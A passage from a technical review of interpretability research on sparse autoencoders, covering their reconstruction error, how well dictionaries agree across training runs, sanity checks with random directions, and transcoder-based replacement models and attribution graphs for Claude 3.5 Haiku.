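| 131,072 | 25% | 74% |
| 1,048,576 | 22% | 85% |
| Unlimited | 19% | 100% |

The fit shows diminishing gains from widening the dictionary over the measured range, but it doesn't establish that the error would ever stop falling. A term that fell as slowly as the error on Gaussian noise would shrink by only 15 per cent between the first and third rows, so it would be hard to distinguish from a constant. A long tail of rare features could look just as flat if α were close to zero, and the frequency test on Claude 3 Sonnet was compatible with a value that small.

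The constant also depends on the method, since it changes with the number of active latents. Nobody has derived it from superposition, and it does not measure the interference that superposition causes. Shi and colleagues point out that the known lower bounds on interference concern linear readouts of feature values, whereas an SAE is a non-linear map that reconstructs the activation.

### What a linear map can predict about the error

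Engels and colleagues looked for structure in the error. They studied 329 SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, using about 247,000 activations from ordinary text. For each SAE, they fitted a linear map to predict the error vector from the original activation. On held-out activations, the map explained between 15 and 72 per cent of the variance, averaged over the coordinates. It explained less for wider SAEs and for those with more active latents. A separate linear formula for the squared length of the error explained between 70 and 95 per cent of its variance.

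The fact that a linear map can predict the error vector from the activation is weaker evidence of structure than it sounds, because the activation also contains any noise. If features occupied some dimensions and noise occupied the rest, a linear map could recover the noise exactly.

The prediction of the squared length is harder to reconcile with structureless noise. Suppose the noise is symmetric around zero and independent of the features. Then the errors e and −e are equally likely and have the same squared length, so the squared length has no linear relationship with the activation. Sparse features do produce such a relationship. Take two missing features with perpendicular directions w₁ and w₂, whose values are 2 and 3 when they are active. The dot product of the error with 2w₁ + 3w₂ equals the squared length of the error, which is 4 when only the first feature is active, 9 when only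 the second is, and 13 when both are.

Engels and colleagues therefore think that much of the error consists of sparse features that the SAE has not learned. The same test gives some support to the picture for activations as a whole, because a linear formula predicts their squared length almost perfectly. But noise that was stronger in some contexts than in others could also pass the test.

The errors also persist as dictionaries get wider, mostly on the same tokens. Engels and colleagues predicted a larger SAE's squared error on each token by multiplying a smaller SAE's squared error on that token by a single constant. The predictions were good, but they got worse as the difference in width grew.

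### Unlearned features, dense structure and introduced error

Engels and colleagues propose that the error has three parts:

1. Unlearned features, which a wider dictionary could still find.
2. Dense structure, meaning anything in the activation that is not a sparse sum of a few directions. It could be Gaussian noise, but it could also be something the model uses.
3. Introduced error, which the SAE adds by getting the values or directions of its own latents slightly wrong.

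They suspect that the linear map mostly captures the unlearned features and dense structure, and that the remainder is mostly introduced error. In the two middle layers they studied most closely, the predictable part shrank as the SAEs widened, while the remainder stayed about the same size for a given number of active latents. In other layers, the remainder also fell somewhat. The fitted curve for Gemma 2 9B levels off above the remainder, so they expect some dense structure to be left at any width.

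They tested this interpretation on artificial activations, using an SAE's reconstructions in place of the originals so that every feature was known. They added noise to these activations to imitate dense structure, and added noise to the SAE's output to introduce error. Their estimates of the dense structure and the error correlated with the true amounts at 0.98 and 0.90. But the method did not work as expected on activations built from random directions, so its success depends on how the features are arranged.

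The two parts of the real errors differed less clearly. An SAE trained on the remainder left 59 per cent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 per cent for an SAE trained on the predictable part. The latents of the SAE trained on the remainder also scored about five percentage points lower on automated interpretability. Both differences are in the expected direction, but small.

Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the remainder may overstate the introduced error. A linear map can separate unlearned features from learned ones only if the two groups lie in different parts of the space. A layer heavily in superposition may have too few dimensions for that, in which case some unlearned features will end up in the remainder. The predictable part is therefore not a reliable estimate of what a wider dictionary could find.

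### Comparing the errors with random ones

Another test of whether the error is noise is to compare its effect on the model with that of random noise. In 2024, Wes Gurnee reported that replacing activations with SAE reconstructions raised a model's loss more than adding random errors of the same length did. This suggested that SAEs systematically removed information the model needed.

Engels and colleagues cite two follow-up studies (Heimersheim and Mendel; Lee and Heimersheim) that used a more realistic random error, shifting each activation along the difference between two other activations chosen at random. Against this baseline, the extra harm disappeared. A likely reason is that activations vary much more in some directions than in others. A completely random error falls mostly in directions where activations hardly vary, and the model may be less sensitive to changes there.

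The correction removes the evidence that SAE errors are unusually harmful, but it does not show that they are harmless. The new baseline consists of differences between real activations, and these differences are highly structured. Engels and colleagues also found that adding either part of the error back to the reconstruction lowered the model's loss roughly in proportion to the size of that part.

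Replacing a model's activations with an SAE's reconstructions can make the model much worse even when the usual score, the share of loss recovered, looks good. Gao and colleagues inserted the reconstructions of an SAE with 16 million latents into GPT-4. The SAE recovered 98.2 per cent of the loss, compared with setting the activations to zero. But they would expect the same loss from a model trained with only 10 per cent of GPT-4's computation.

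### Variance and behavioural effect

Measuring the error by variance assumes that the directions in which activations vary most also matter most to the model's computation. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) questioned this assumption in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*. They inserted the SAE's output into the model, ran the remaining layers, and trained the SAE to keep the model's predictions close to the original ones. They kept the model's weights fixed and retained the sparsity penalty. One version of this end-to-end training also trained the SAE to keep the activations in later layers close to their original values.

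The following results are for three SAEs at the same point in GPT-2 small. Braun and colleagues chose these SAEs because they increased the model's loss by similar amounts.

| Training objective | Active latents per token | Live latents | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct the activation | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Preserve the predictions | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Preserve the predictions and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

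The standard SAE therefore needed about twice as many active latents to preserve the model's performance equally well. Making it wider or training it on more data did not noticeably close the gap. The SAEs trained end to end reconstructed the activations at their own layer less accurately, so the standard SAE would have ranked first by reconstruction error.

Shi and colleagues describe an example from Braun and colleagues, who examined the direction of greatest variance at one point in the model. Replacing its value with one from another input had almost no effect on the model's behaviour after the first token. The standard SAE still used 593 latents for this direction, while an end-to-end SAE used two.

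One weakness of end-to-end training is that an SAE can preserve the model's predictions while changing how the model computes them. When Braun and colleagues trained SAEs only to preserve the predictions, the activations in later layers differed from the originals much more than with a standard SAE. Training the SAEs to preserve those later activations as well largely avoided this.

Conversely, a small share of the variance can have a large effect. Shi and colleagues describe a July 2026 report by Gurnee and colleagues, which looks for the parts of an activation that influence what a model is disposed to say. For each token in the vocabulary, Gurnee's team estimated the direction in activation space that most increases the chance of producing that token now or later, averaged over many contexts. To get a vector for each concept, they took the activation from a prompt such as "Tell me about"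 followed by the concept, and subtracted the average for a hundred other concepts. They then approximated each concept vector with a sparse combination of 16 token directions.

This sparse component typically accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance in the concept vectors. To test its effect, Gurnee and colleagues asked the model for examples of a category and replaced the component with that of another concept. The other concept appeared among the model's top five outputs in 59 per cent of trials. When they replaced everything except the sparse component, this happened in only 5 per cent of trials.

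If a dictionary lost only this component, it would still explain at least 93 per cent of the variance of these concept vectors. However, Gurnee and colleagues did not test whether SAE reconstructions lose it. They also chose the directions because they influence the model's words, so a test that scores those words favours those directions. Shi and colleagues add that Gurnee and colleagues' report is self-published, uses proprietary models and has no known replication.

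The fraction of variance explained can also mislead when researchers compare activations of different sizes. If the variance of the activations grows faster than the error, the fraction rises even if the error has not shrunk. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), a personal research log, reports a case where the fraction rose with scale while the SAEs preserved the model's behaviour less well.

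Variance can still show whether a particular method is improving overall. Gao and colleagues found a smooth relationship between reconstruction error and the model's loss when they changed only the width of one type of SAE. But reconstruction error is a poor guide to which directions matter, and it cannot rule out that the missing part contains something important.

### What could explain the floor

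Some of the error is almost certainly due to rare features. The predictable part shrinks as dictionaries grow, and even the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet missed many rare concepts. This explanation favours the literal reading most, because the dictionaries would only be missing more features of the kind they already contain. But it doesn't easily explain the part of the error that stays constant as dictionaries grow, unless there are so many rare features that this part shrinks too slowly to see.

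Dense structure would explain a constant part more directly. Training discourages a sparse dictionary from representing a property that is active on most inputs, because doing so would incur the sparsity penalty or use up one of the k active latents almost every time. Gao and colleagues saw signs of this in GPT-2 small, where the two densest latents in their SAEs tracked position in the text. One was active on about 40 per cent of tokens and grew stronger towards the end, while the other was active on about 35 per cent and was strongest near the beginning. Both seemed to represent something even denser, and the limit on active latents probably cut off its weaker values. Position in the text is neither rare nor noise, so a dictionary that omitted it would leave out real structure.

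If dense structure is the main cause, adding a small channel without a sparsity constraint to the SAE should lower the floor. Engels and colleagues suggest such a channel to improve the design. Curved features are a less natural explanation. They can add to the error at any given width, but Shi and colleagues note that curvature alone does not imply a floor.

The SAE itself can also cause errors. Cui and colleagues give another example, with three features whose directions lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and whose values are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. An SAE with exactly the right directions computes 0.3, 0 and 0 instead. Its reconstruction lacks a quarter of the activation's squared length, although the dictionary is complete and the activation contains no noise. A more thorough search could find 0.4, 0.2 and 0, which reconstruct the activation perfectly but are still not the true values.

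Engels and colleagues tried a search of this kind on the SAEs for Gemma 2 9B. They kept the dictionary's directions and the number of active latents the same, but used a stronger algorithm to choose the latents' values. This reduced the unexplained variance by only 3 to 5 per cent and left the constant remainder almost unchanged. The encoder's mistakes in choosing values therefore seem to account for little of that remainder, although the directions could still be wrong.

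Allowing more active latents does not remove the floor either, since the constant that Gao and colleagues fitted for GPT-4 falls only slightly when the number of active latents quadruples. Their formula applies only while few latents are active, and a dictionary with many more active latents would no longer be sparse.

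## Is there one right dictionary?

Besides measuring what a dictionary leaves out (its reconstruction error), a researcher can compare the contents of different dictionaries for the same layer. If the wider network exists and good dictionaries recover its neurons, those dictionaries should agree.

Leask and colleagues divide this expectation into three conditions. Canonical units would have to be unique, complete and atomic (indivisible). They tested completeness by moving latents from a wide dictionary into a narrow one, and atomicity by training a second dictionary on the directions of the first. Comparisons between training runs test uniqueness.

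### Moving latents between dictionaries

Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents. They add a latent from a wider SAE to a narrower one and measure the change in squared error, a method they call stitching. Suppose an activation contains a feature with value 1 along a unit vector w. If the narrow SAE doesn't reconstruct this feature at all, its error is 1, and adding a latent for w reduces the error to 0. If the narrow SAE already reconstructs w, adding the latent makes the reconstruction 2w and raises the error from 0 to 1. So a latent that lowers the error adds missing information, and one that raises it mostly duplicates what the narrow SAE already captures.

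Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so Leask and colleagues classified each latent in the wide SAE by its highest cosine similarity to any decoder direction in the narrow SAE. Adding latents with a similarity below 0.7 tended to reduce the error, so they classed these as novel. They classed the rest as duplicates and used them to replace the similar latents in the narrow SAE.

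An SAE with 1,536 latents had 657 with no close match in an SAE with 768. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure", and on text where it was active, the narrow SAE's error rose about twice as much as the wide one's. Adding all 657 to the narrow SAE cut its squared error by almost 10 per cent. The wide SAE's error was about 18 per cent lower than the narrow SAE's original error, so missing information accounts for roughly half of the wide SAE's advantage.

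Missing latents in a narrow dictionary are compatible with the literal reading, but the duplicates are harder to reconcile with it. Some came from feature splitting, while others each closely resembled several narrow latents, as if the wide SAE had combined them.

The line between the two kinds is also less sharp than it sounds. Shi and colleagues point out that the threshold divides a continuous range of similarities. Leask and colleagues had to lower the threshold to 0.4 for two SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B.

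### A dictionary of a dictionary

Leask and colleagues tested whether latents are atomic by training a second SAE, a meta-SAE, to rebuild the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE used an average of about four of its 2,304 meta-latents per direction and explained 55 per cent of the variance in the directions.

One of the original latents responds to Albert Einstein. The meta-SAE rebuilds its direction as a weighted sum of meta-latents for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, Germany, electricity, and words that start with a capital E. It rebuilds the latent for rugby from meta-latents that include sports, words starting with R, and Ireland. Each meta-latent helps rebuild more than one latent, and Leask and colleagues labelled it by what those latents have in common.

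To check such labels, they gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a latent's parts and asked which of five latents the parts belonged to. It chose correctly 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for random guessing. But the four wrong options were latents picked at random, so a rough idea of the topic would often have been enough to pick the right one.

The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents trained on the model's activations. This supports the view that wide dictionaries contain latents that combine what narrower dictionaries represent separately. A sparsity penalty would produce such combinations, as with the "blue square" latent.

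However, the model could have a single Einstein feature whose direction lies near those of related features, as in the small word networks of Prieto and colleagues. A meta-SAE could split such a direction into parts too. The meta-SAE also leaves 45 per cent of the variance unexplained, which might include whatever is specific to each latent.

Shi and colleagues note that the meta-SAE reconstructs decoder weights and involves no test on activations or interventions. It therefore can't show that the model uses the parts.

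### Training the same dictionary twice

Two SAEs with the same width and training data can still differ, because training begins from random weights. Leask and colleagues compared two such SAEs. Shi and colleagues report that each had 3,072 latents. For 94 per cent of the latents in one SAE, the other had a latent with a decoder similarity of at least 0.7.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found much less agreement in wider dictionaries. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order, and paired the latents one to one to maximise the average similarity. A latent counted as shared if its encoder and decoder directions gave it the same partner, each with a similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42 per cent were shared, and the figure was 30 per cent for SAEs with 131,072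 latents on Llama 3 8B.

Researchers trained nine SAEs on Pythia and found that about 35 per cent of the latents in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight. These unshared latents were harder to interpret on average, but some had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. The latent matched to it in another SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words. A researcher who trained only the second SAE might never have learned that the layer carries this information.

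Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the initial weights. They took one SAE as a reference and counted how many of the other 95 contained a match for each of its latents. On average, a latent had a match in about 75 per cent of them.

| Comparison | Dictionary width | How training limits active latents | Directions that must match | Latents matched between two runs |
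|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leask and colleagues, GPT-2 small | 3,072 | L1 penalty | Decoder | 94% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues, GPT-2 | 16,384 | Fixed number | Decoder | about 75% |
| Paulo and Belrose, Pythia-160M | 32,768 | Fixed number | Encoder and decoder | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose, Llama 3 8B | 131,072 | Fixed number | Encoder and decoder | 30% |

The rows differ in several ways at once, so width alone doesn't explain the decline. But Paulo and Belrose varied width by itself on Pythia, and agreement fell as the SAEs got wider. Allowing more active latents also reduced agreement, while longer training increased it. They found more agreement with an L1 penalty than with a fixed number of active latents.

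Gerasimov and colleagues confirmed the effect of the penalty. With an L1 penalty and about 62 active latents, 81 per cent of latents reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the runs, compared with 52 per cent when the number of active latents was fixed at 64. The L1 dictionary was more reproducible but less accurate, explaining 83 per cent of the variance compared with 89.

### Stable latents and stable subspaces

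Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95 per cent of runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5 per cent. In their main set-up, about half the latents were stable and a tenth were unstable. The unstable share fell with more training but levelled off at about 8 per cent after 10 billion tokens.

Removing a random set of stable latents damaged both the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The four-to-one ratio was to allow for unstable latents being active less often. The unstable latents also tended to respond to surface details. Automatic descriptions mentioned substrings for 39 per cent of them, against 11 per cent of the stable ones.

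As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable latents was far smaller than in the trained model, although many latents still received high interpretability scores. Agreement between runs therefore distinguishes a trained model from an untrained one in a case where automated interpretability scores may not.

The unstable latents changed direction from run to run, but together they occupied much the same part of activation space, so they were not simply noise. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that different runs yield different directions within a shared subspace, much as two people could describe positions on the same floor using axes turned at different angles.

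One artificial example had 100 known features in 32 dimensions. The directions of 20 features all lay in one plane, and the other 80 had separate directions outside it. Sparse autoencoders recovered the 80 in nearly every run but found latents for the 20 only about a quarter of the time. Each of the 20 has a definite direction, but the part of an activation in the plane consists of only two numbers. When several of these features are active, many combinations give the same two numbers.

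The example shows how a real list of features could produce unstable latents. The example would look much the same if the model had one two-dimensional feature instead of a list of 20, as on the third reading. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that every unstable latent in a language model arises this way.

The subspaces are large, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. By Gerasimov and colleagues' measure, the unstable latents spread over about 60 per cent of the layer's dimensions, compared with 80 per cent for the stable ones. On average, a random direction has 60 per cent of its squared length inside any fixed subspace that spans 60 per cent of the dimensions, so even unrelated sets of latents would overlap substantially.

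### Agreement from a shared start

Training runs can also agree because they started from the same directions. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Brzozowski and Chung, who distinguish agreement at the end of training from convergence, in which dictionaries that start out different become more similar. They re-examined archetypal dictionaries, whose directions must stay close to combinations of data points and which had seemed unusually stable. The runs behind that result had all used the same starting directions, so their dictionaries were identical before training began. When runs started from independently chosen directions, the constraint gave no advantage in Brzozowski and Chung's setting.

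The same problem affects comparisons between layers. Paulo and Belrose learned from the DeepMind interpretability team that every SAE in its public collection for Gemma 2 had the same random seed. They suspect that the shared seed helped other researchers match latents between adjacent layers of those models.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) conjectures that starting weights affect agreement on single directions more than agreement on subspaces. Shi and colleagues report related evidence from Bhalla and colleagues, who found that directions from different runs aligned weakly overall but more closely within the group of latents covering a single curved feature.

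### Dictionaries with random directions

If learned directions matter, a dictionary with random ones should do badly. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* by training three kinds of restricted SAE. In the first, the decoder directions stay at their random starting values. In the second, they can change but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their starting directions. In the third, the encoder's directions are fixed, so chance largely determines which inputs activate each latent.

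The table gives results for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using SAEs with 73,728 latents, about 160 of them active. Detection measures how accurately one latent identifies a concept such as sentiment or language, where guessing scores 0.5. In the editing test, the researchers might, for example, copy latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" to make the model place Paris in Japan without changing the language it gives for Paris. The editing score averages success at changing the chosen fact and at leaving the others unchanged.

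| Dictionary | Variance explained | Detection | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The SAE kept near its random start also nearly matched the trained one on automated interpretability, with 0.88 against 0.90. But that SAE is less random than it looks, because each latent can still move a long way towards a real feature. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to any one direction perpendicular to that starting point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1 (this calculation is not from the paper). The encoder can also learn when the latent should be active, which is what automated interpretability measures. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum similarity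 to 0.95, which reduces the 0.6 to about 0.31, the editing score fell only to 0.68 and detection to 0.64. The variance explained dropped to 0.69.

The fully fixed dictionaries did worse in some cases. Across two layers of Gemma 2 2B and one of Llama 3 8B, the trained SAEs explained significantly more variance than restricted SAEs in all 30 comparisons. They were significantly better at detection in 21 of them and at editing in 20. The editing test is hard to interpret outside layer 12 of Gemma, because an edit that changes nothing scores about 0.5 by leaving the other facts alone. On Llama, one failed dictionary that explained none of the variance scored 0.485, while the trained SAEs scored about 0.53. At layer 12, where the trained SAE scored well above 0.5, fixing the decoder at random removed most of its advantage.

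Agreement between runs would be a stricter test. Suppose two SAEs are kept near independent random starts, and one latent from each moves as far as allowed towards the same feature. The similarity between the two latents would be only about 0.36, well below the usual threshold of 0.7. But the test depends on the starts being independent. If the SAEs shared a start and had fixed decoders, their decoder directions would match perfectly even though training hadn't changed them.

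### Whether the target or the method is at fault

A defender of the literal reading can reply that the method is at fault, as with absorption. Paulo and Belrose themselves attribute the disagreement between runs to the SAE's loss function, which has many local optima where training can stop.

Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 features active in each activation. They gave four types of SAE the correct width and the correct number of active latents. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, three of the four types recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, although they explained about 71 per cent of the variance. They found the common features and missed nearly all the rest. The fourth type, which uses a fixed number of active latents on every input, recovered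 43 per cent. When all features were equally common, the fourth type recovered 99.9 per cent and the other three recovered almost none.

The reply is sound within its limits, and it also explains some of the disagreement on real models. If SAEs learn rare features badly, wider dictionaries should contain more latents that differ between runs. Paulo and Belrose found that the least frequently active latents were the least likely to have a match, though some frequently active latents also had none.

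But if disagreement between dictionaries is always the method's fault, no comparison of dictionaries could count against the literal reading. Its defenders therefore need a method that recovers known features in artificial data and also finds the same features from run to run in real networks. The best method on artificial data does not yet do both. On Gemma 2 2B, versions of it with random parts were again competitive with the trained version, and SAEs of this type agree less between runs than those with an L1 penalty.

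Agreement between runs would not be enough either, because all runs minimise the same loss and can therefore make the same mistake. Absorption lowers that loss whatever the starting weights, so the same general latent could fail to fire on the same words in every run. The stable latents found by Gerasimov and colleagues are the best candidates so far for neurons of the wider network, because they matter to the model's predictions and are mostly absent when the model is untrained. But their stability was measured at a fixed dictionary width. Canonical units would also have to survive a change of width, and the comparisons by Leask and colleagues suggest that many latents would split or combine.

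## Replacement models: building the wider network explicitly

A sparse autoencoder recovers a list of values in one layer, but in the 2022 picture the wider network also has connections through which its neurons compute one another's values. Researchers have since built wide sparse networks that can run in place of parts of a model.

### From rebuilding activations to imitating a layer

Suppose a researcher has SAE latents from before and after an MLP layer and wants to know how the earlier ones produce the later ones. An earlier latent usually affects many of the thousands of neurons in between, and its effect through each neuron depends on whether that neuron's other inputs have switched it on. A measurement of the connection on one model input may therefore not hold for the next.

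Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, give the example of a latent for Polish surnames that helps activate a later latent on one sentence. We can't tell from this measurement whether English surnames would have the same effect, or whether Polish surnames always do.

They avoid the problem with a transcoder, a wide sparse layer that learns to produce the MLP layer's output from its input x:

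z = ReLU(Wₑx + c)

t = W_d z + b.

Training minimises

|MLP(x) − t|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ).

These are almost the equations of an SAE, but the target is the MLP layer's output instead of its input. As in an SAE, each latent has an encoder vector (a row of Wₑ) and a decoder vector (a column of W_d).

A transcoder is an MLP layer with many more neurons, few of them active at once, like a layer of the wider network in the 2022 picture. However, its latents may not be the wider network's neurons. The loss contains the same sparsity penalty as before, so splitting and absorption can affect transcoders too.

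Training transcoders to imitate a layer's computation did not make their latents harder to interpret than an SAE's. Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 random latents from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE for the same layer of Pythia-410M, without knowing which were which. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder latents and 38 of the SAE latents, though 6 of those transcoder latents and 16 of those SAE latents seemed to respond to a single token regardless of context. In models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders also did at least as well as SAEs at preserving the model's loss with few active latents.

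### A fixed weight between two latents

Two transcoders in different layers communicate through the residual stream. If latent i has the value zᵢ and the decoder vector dᵢ, it adds zᵢdᵢ to the stream. A latent j in a later layer takes the dot product of the stream with its encoder vector eⱼ. The part of the result that comes directly from latent i is

zᵢ(dᵢ · eⱼ).

The value zᵢ changes with the input, but the dot product depends only on the transcoders' weights. It therefore acts like the weight between two neurons in the wider network.

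In a small example (not from a paper), the residual stream has three dimensions. Two earlier latents have decoder vectors (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0.6, −0.8). A later latent has encoder vector (1, 0.5, 0.5) and a bias of −0.5. The fixed weights to the later latent are 0.6 + 0.4 = 1 from the first latent and 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1 from the second. If nothing else writes to the stream, two inputs might give the following results.

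| | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| Values of the two earlier latents | 2 and 3 | 0.4 and 3 |
| Their contributions | 2 and −0.3 | 0.4 and −0.3 |
| Sum, including the bias | 1.2 | −0.4 |
| Value of the later latent | 1.2 | 0 |

The weights are the same for both inputs. On input B, the first latent still pushes the later one towards activating, but not enough to overcome the bias.

The formula covers only the direct effect at a single position in the text. A latent can also act through latents in intermediate layers, and attention can carry its signal to another position. An attention head multiplies that signal by a score that depends on the input, so the strength of a connection through attention isn't fixed. Most transformers also rescale the residual stream before each layer by a factor that varies with the input.

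Researchers can apply the same method to tokens by taking the dot product of a latent's encoder vector with each token's embedding. For one latent in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". Dunefsky and colleagues could therefore infer from the weights alone that the latent responds to European surnames, mostly Polish ones.

### Latents that write to every later layer

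Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced all the MLP layers of a model at once. When they used a separate transcoder for each layer, they often found chains of similar latents activating one another. They gave a model the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which it should complete with "Denmark", and found a path of length seven consisting entirely of latents for Copenhagen. One likely reason is that the residual stream grows in magnitude from layer to layer in many models, so a model has to amplify older information repeatedly to keep newer information from obscuring it.

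Their alternative is a cross-layer transcoder. Each latent reads from the residual stream at one layer but has a separate decoder vector for the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. If aₖ holds the values of the latents that read at layer k, the transcoder's estimate of the MLP output at layer l is

ŷₗ = W₁→ₗ a₁ + W₂→ₗ a₂ + … + Wₗ→ₗ aₗ.

Training minimises the squared error summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty. A single latent for Copenhagen in the first layer can then replace the whole chain.

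The extra decoder vectors increase the compute needed for training. For a model with L layers, a cross-layer transcoder has about L/2 times as many decoder weights as separate transcoders with the same number of latents. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one with 5 million latents for Gemma 2 9B would take about 3,800 hours on a single H100 GPU. They argue that the extra compute is justified because a cross-layer transcoder needs fewer latents to perform as well as separate transcoders.

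Researchers at Anthropic trained cross-layer transcoders on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight production model. The largest transcoder for the research model had 10 million latents across all layers, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of 11.5 per cent. The largest for Haiku had 30 million latents, with an average of 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7 per cent. Even at this size, the transcoders failed to capture a substantial part of what the MLP layers do.

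### Running the wide network alone

A replacement model is a copy of the original model in which transcoders replace the MLP layers. In the full version, the attention layers work as usual, but their inputs depend on the transcoders' outputs, so an error in an early layer changes the input to every later one. The transcoders also have to handle activations unlike those in their training data, which all came from the original model.

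The largest replacement model for the 18-layer model chose the same most likely next token as the original on 50 per cent of the test prompts. To filter out trivial cases, Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts on which the original predicted the right token with less than 80 per cent confidence, so the figure doesn't measure how often the two models would agree on ordinary text. Agreement on half of these prompts is far better than chance, since the models choose among thousands of tokens. But if the trained model were just a noisy copy of this wide network, the two should agree much more often.

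### Matching the original on one prompt

To study a single prompt closely, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, its rescaling factors and the output of every MLP layer. The local model copies the attention patterns and rescaling factors. Wherever the transcoder's output differs from the recorded MLP output, an error node adds the difference. All the activations and outputs then match the original exactly.

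The match would be exact even if the transcoder's latents were never active, because the error nodes would then supply the entire output of every MLP layer. It is therefore not evidence that the latents are good. A local model is informative only to the extent that the latents supply that output instead. The error nodes are also constants calculated for one prompt, so the match can fail when a researcher changes something inside the model.

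Another advantage of fixing the attention patterns and rescaling factors is that the threshold at each latent is the only non-linear step left. The input to a latent is therefore a sum of contributions from earlier latents, the prompt's tokens and the error nodes.

An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows leading from the prompt to the output. Each arrow's strength is the value of the earlier latent multiplied by a weight. This weight includes routes through attention, using the attention patterns recorded for the prompt, so it can differ between prompts, unlike the fixed weight between two transcoder latents.

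Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. Ameisen and colleagues remove the least influential parts, which typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the behaviour explained by about 20 per cent. They then group latents with similar roles by hand.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might produce this answer by first identifying the state as Texas, or by using a memorised link between Dallas and Austin.

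In the attribution graph, latents for Dallas activate latents for Texas. Latents for the word "capital" activate others that promote the names of capitals. The Texas latents and the capital-promoting latents both feed into latents that promote "Austin". The graph also has direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so a shortcut seems to operate alongside the two-step route.

Lindsey and colleagues chose groups of latents, then tested this account by changing the original model's activations. When they suppressed the Dallas latents, the Texas latents weakened, the capital-promoting latents hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the capital-promoting latents, the model gave answers that were not capitals.

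They also ran the prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and identified the latents for California. When they suppressed the Texas latents in the original prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is the most persuasive of the tests, because a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not explain the answer "Sacramento". It is good evidence that the model represents the state and uses it to find the capital.

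Lindsey and colleagues changed whole groups of latents at once, so the tests support the outline of the graph more than its details. The groups are also more mixed than their labels suggest. One Texas latent, for example, responds to text about law and government in Texas, which has little to do with this prompt. The results are therefore also compatible with the descriptive reading.

Researchers can study individual latents more closely in arithmetic, because they can check when each latent is active on every possible sum. On the prompt "calc: 36+59=", Ameisen and colleagues found that Haiku computes the last digit and the approximate size of the answer along separate paths. On the last-digit path, some latents act like entries in a lookup table. For example, one group is active when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9.

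These intermediate latents are necessary because a latent cannot detect a sum directly from the two numbers. Suppose a latent is active on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Its input adds a contribution from each number, so its total input over these two cases equals its total input over 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. It must therefore also be active on at least one of those, although neither adds up to 5. Widening the layer doesn't remove this limit for any single latent, so the wider network also needs depth.

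When the researchers suppressed the latents for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 for the last digit. If the same pattern held, suppressing the latents for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into coincidences like the first result.

### How much the latents account for

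Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. They first scale the absolute strengths of each node's incoming arrows to add up to one. The completeness score is the share of this input that comes from latents and tokens, with more weight on nodes that have more influence on the output. The replacement score is the share of influence along whole paths to the output that starts at the prompt's tokens. The rest starts at error nodes.

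They give the following figures for the 18-layer model, using 10 million latents in both cases.

| | Cross-layer transcoder | Separate transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness score | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Replacement score | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Average path length | 2.3 | 3.7 |

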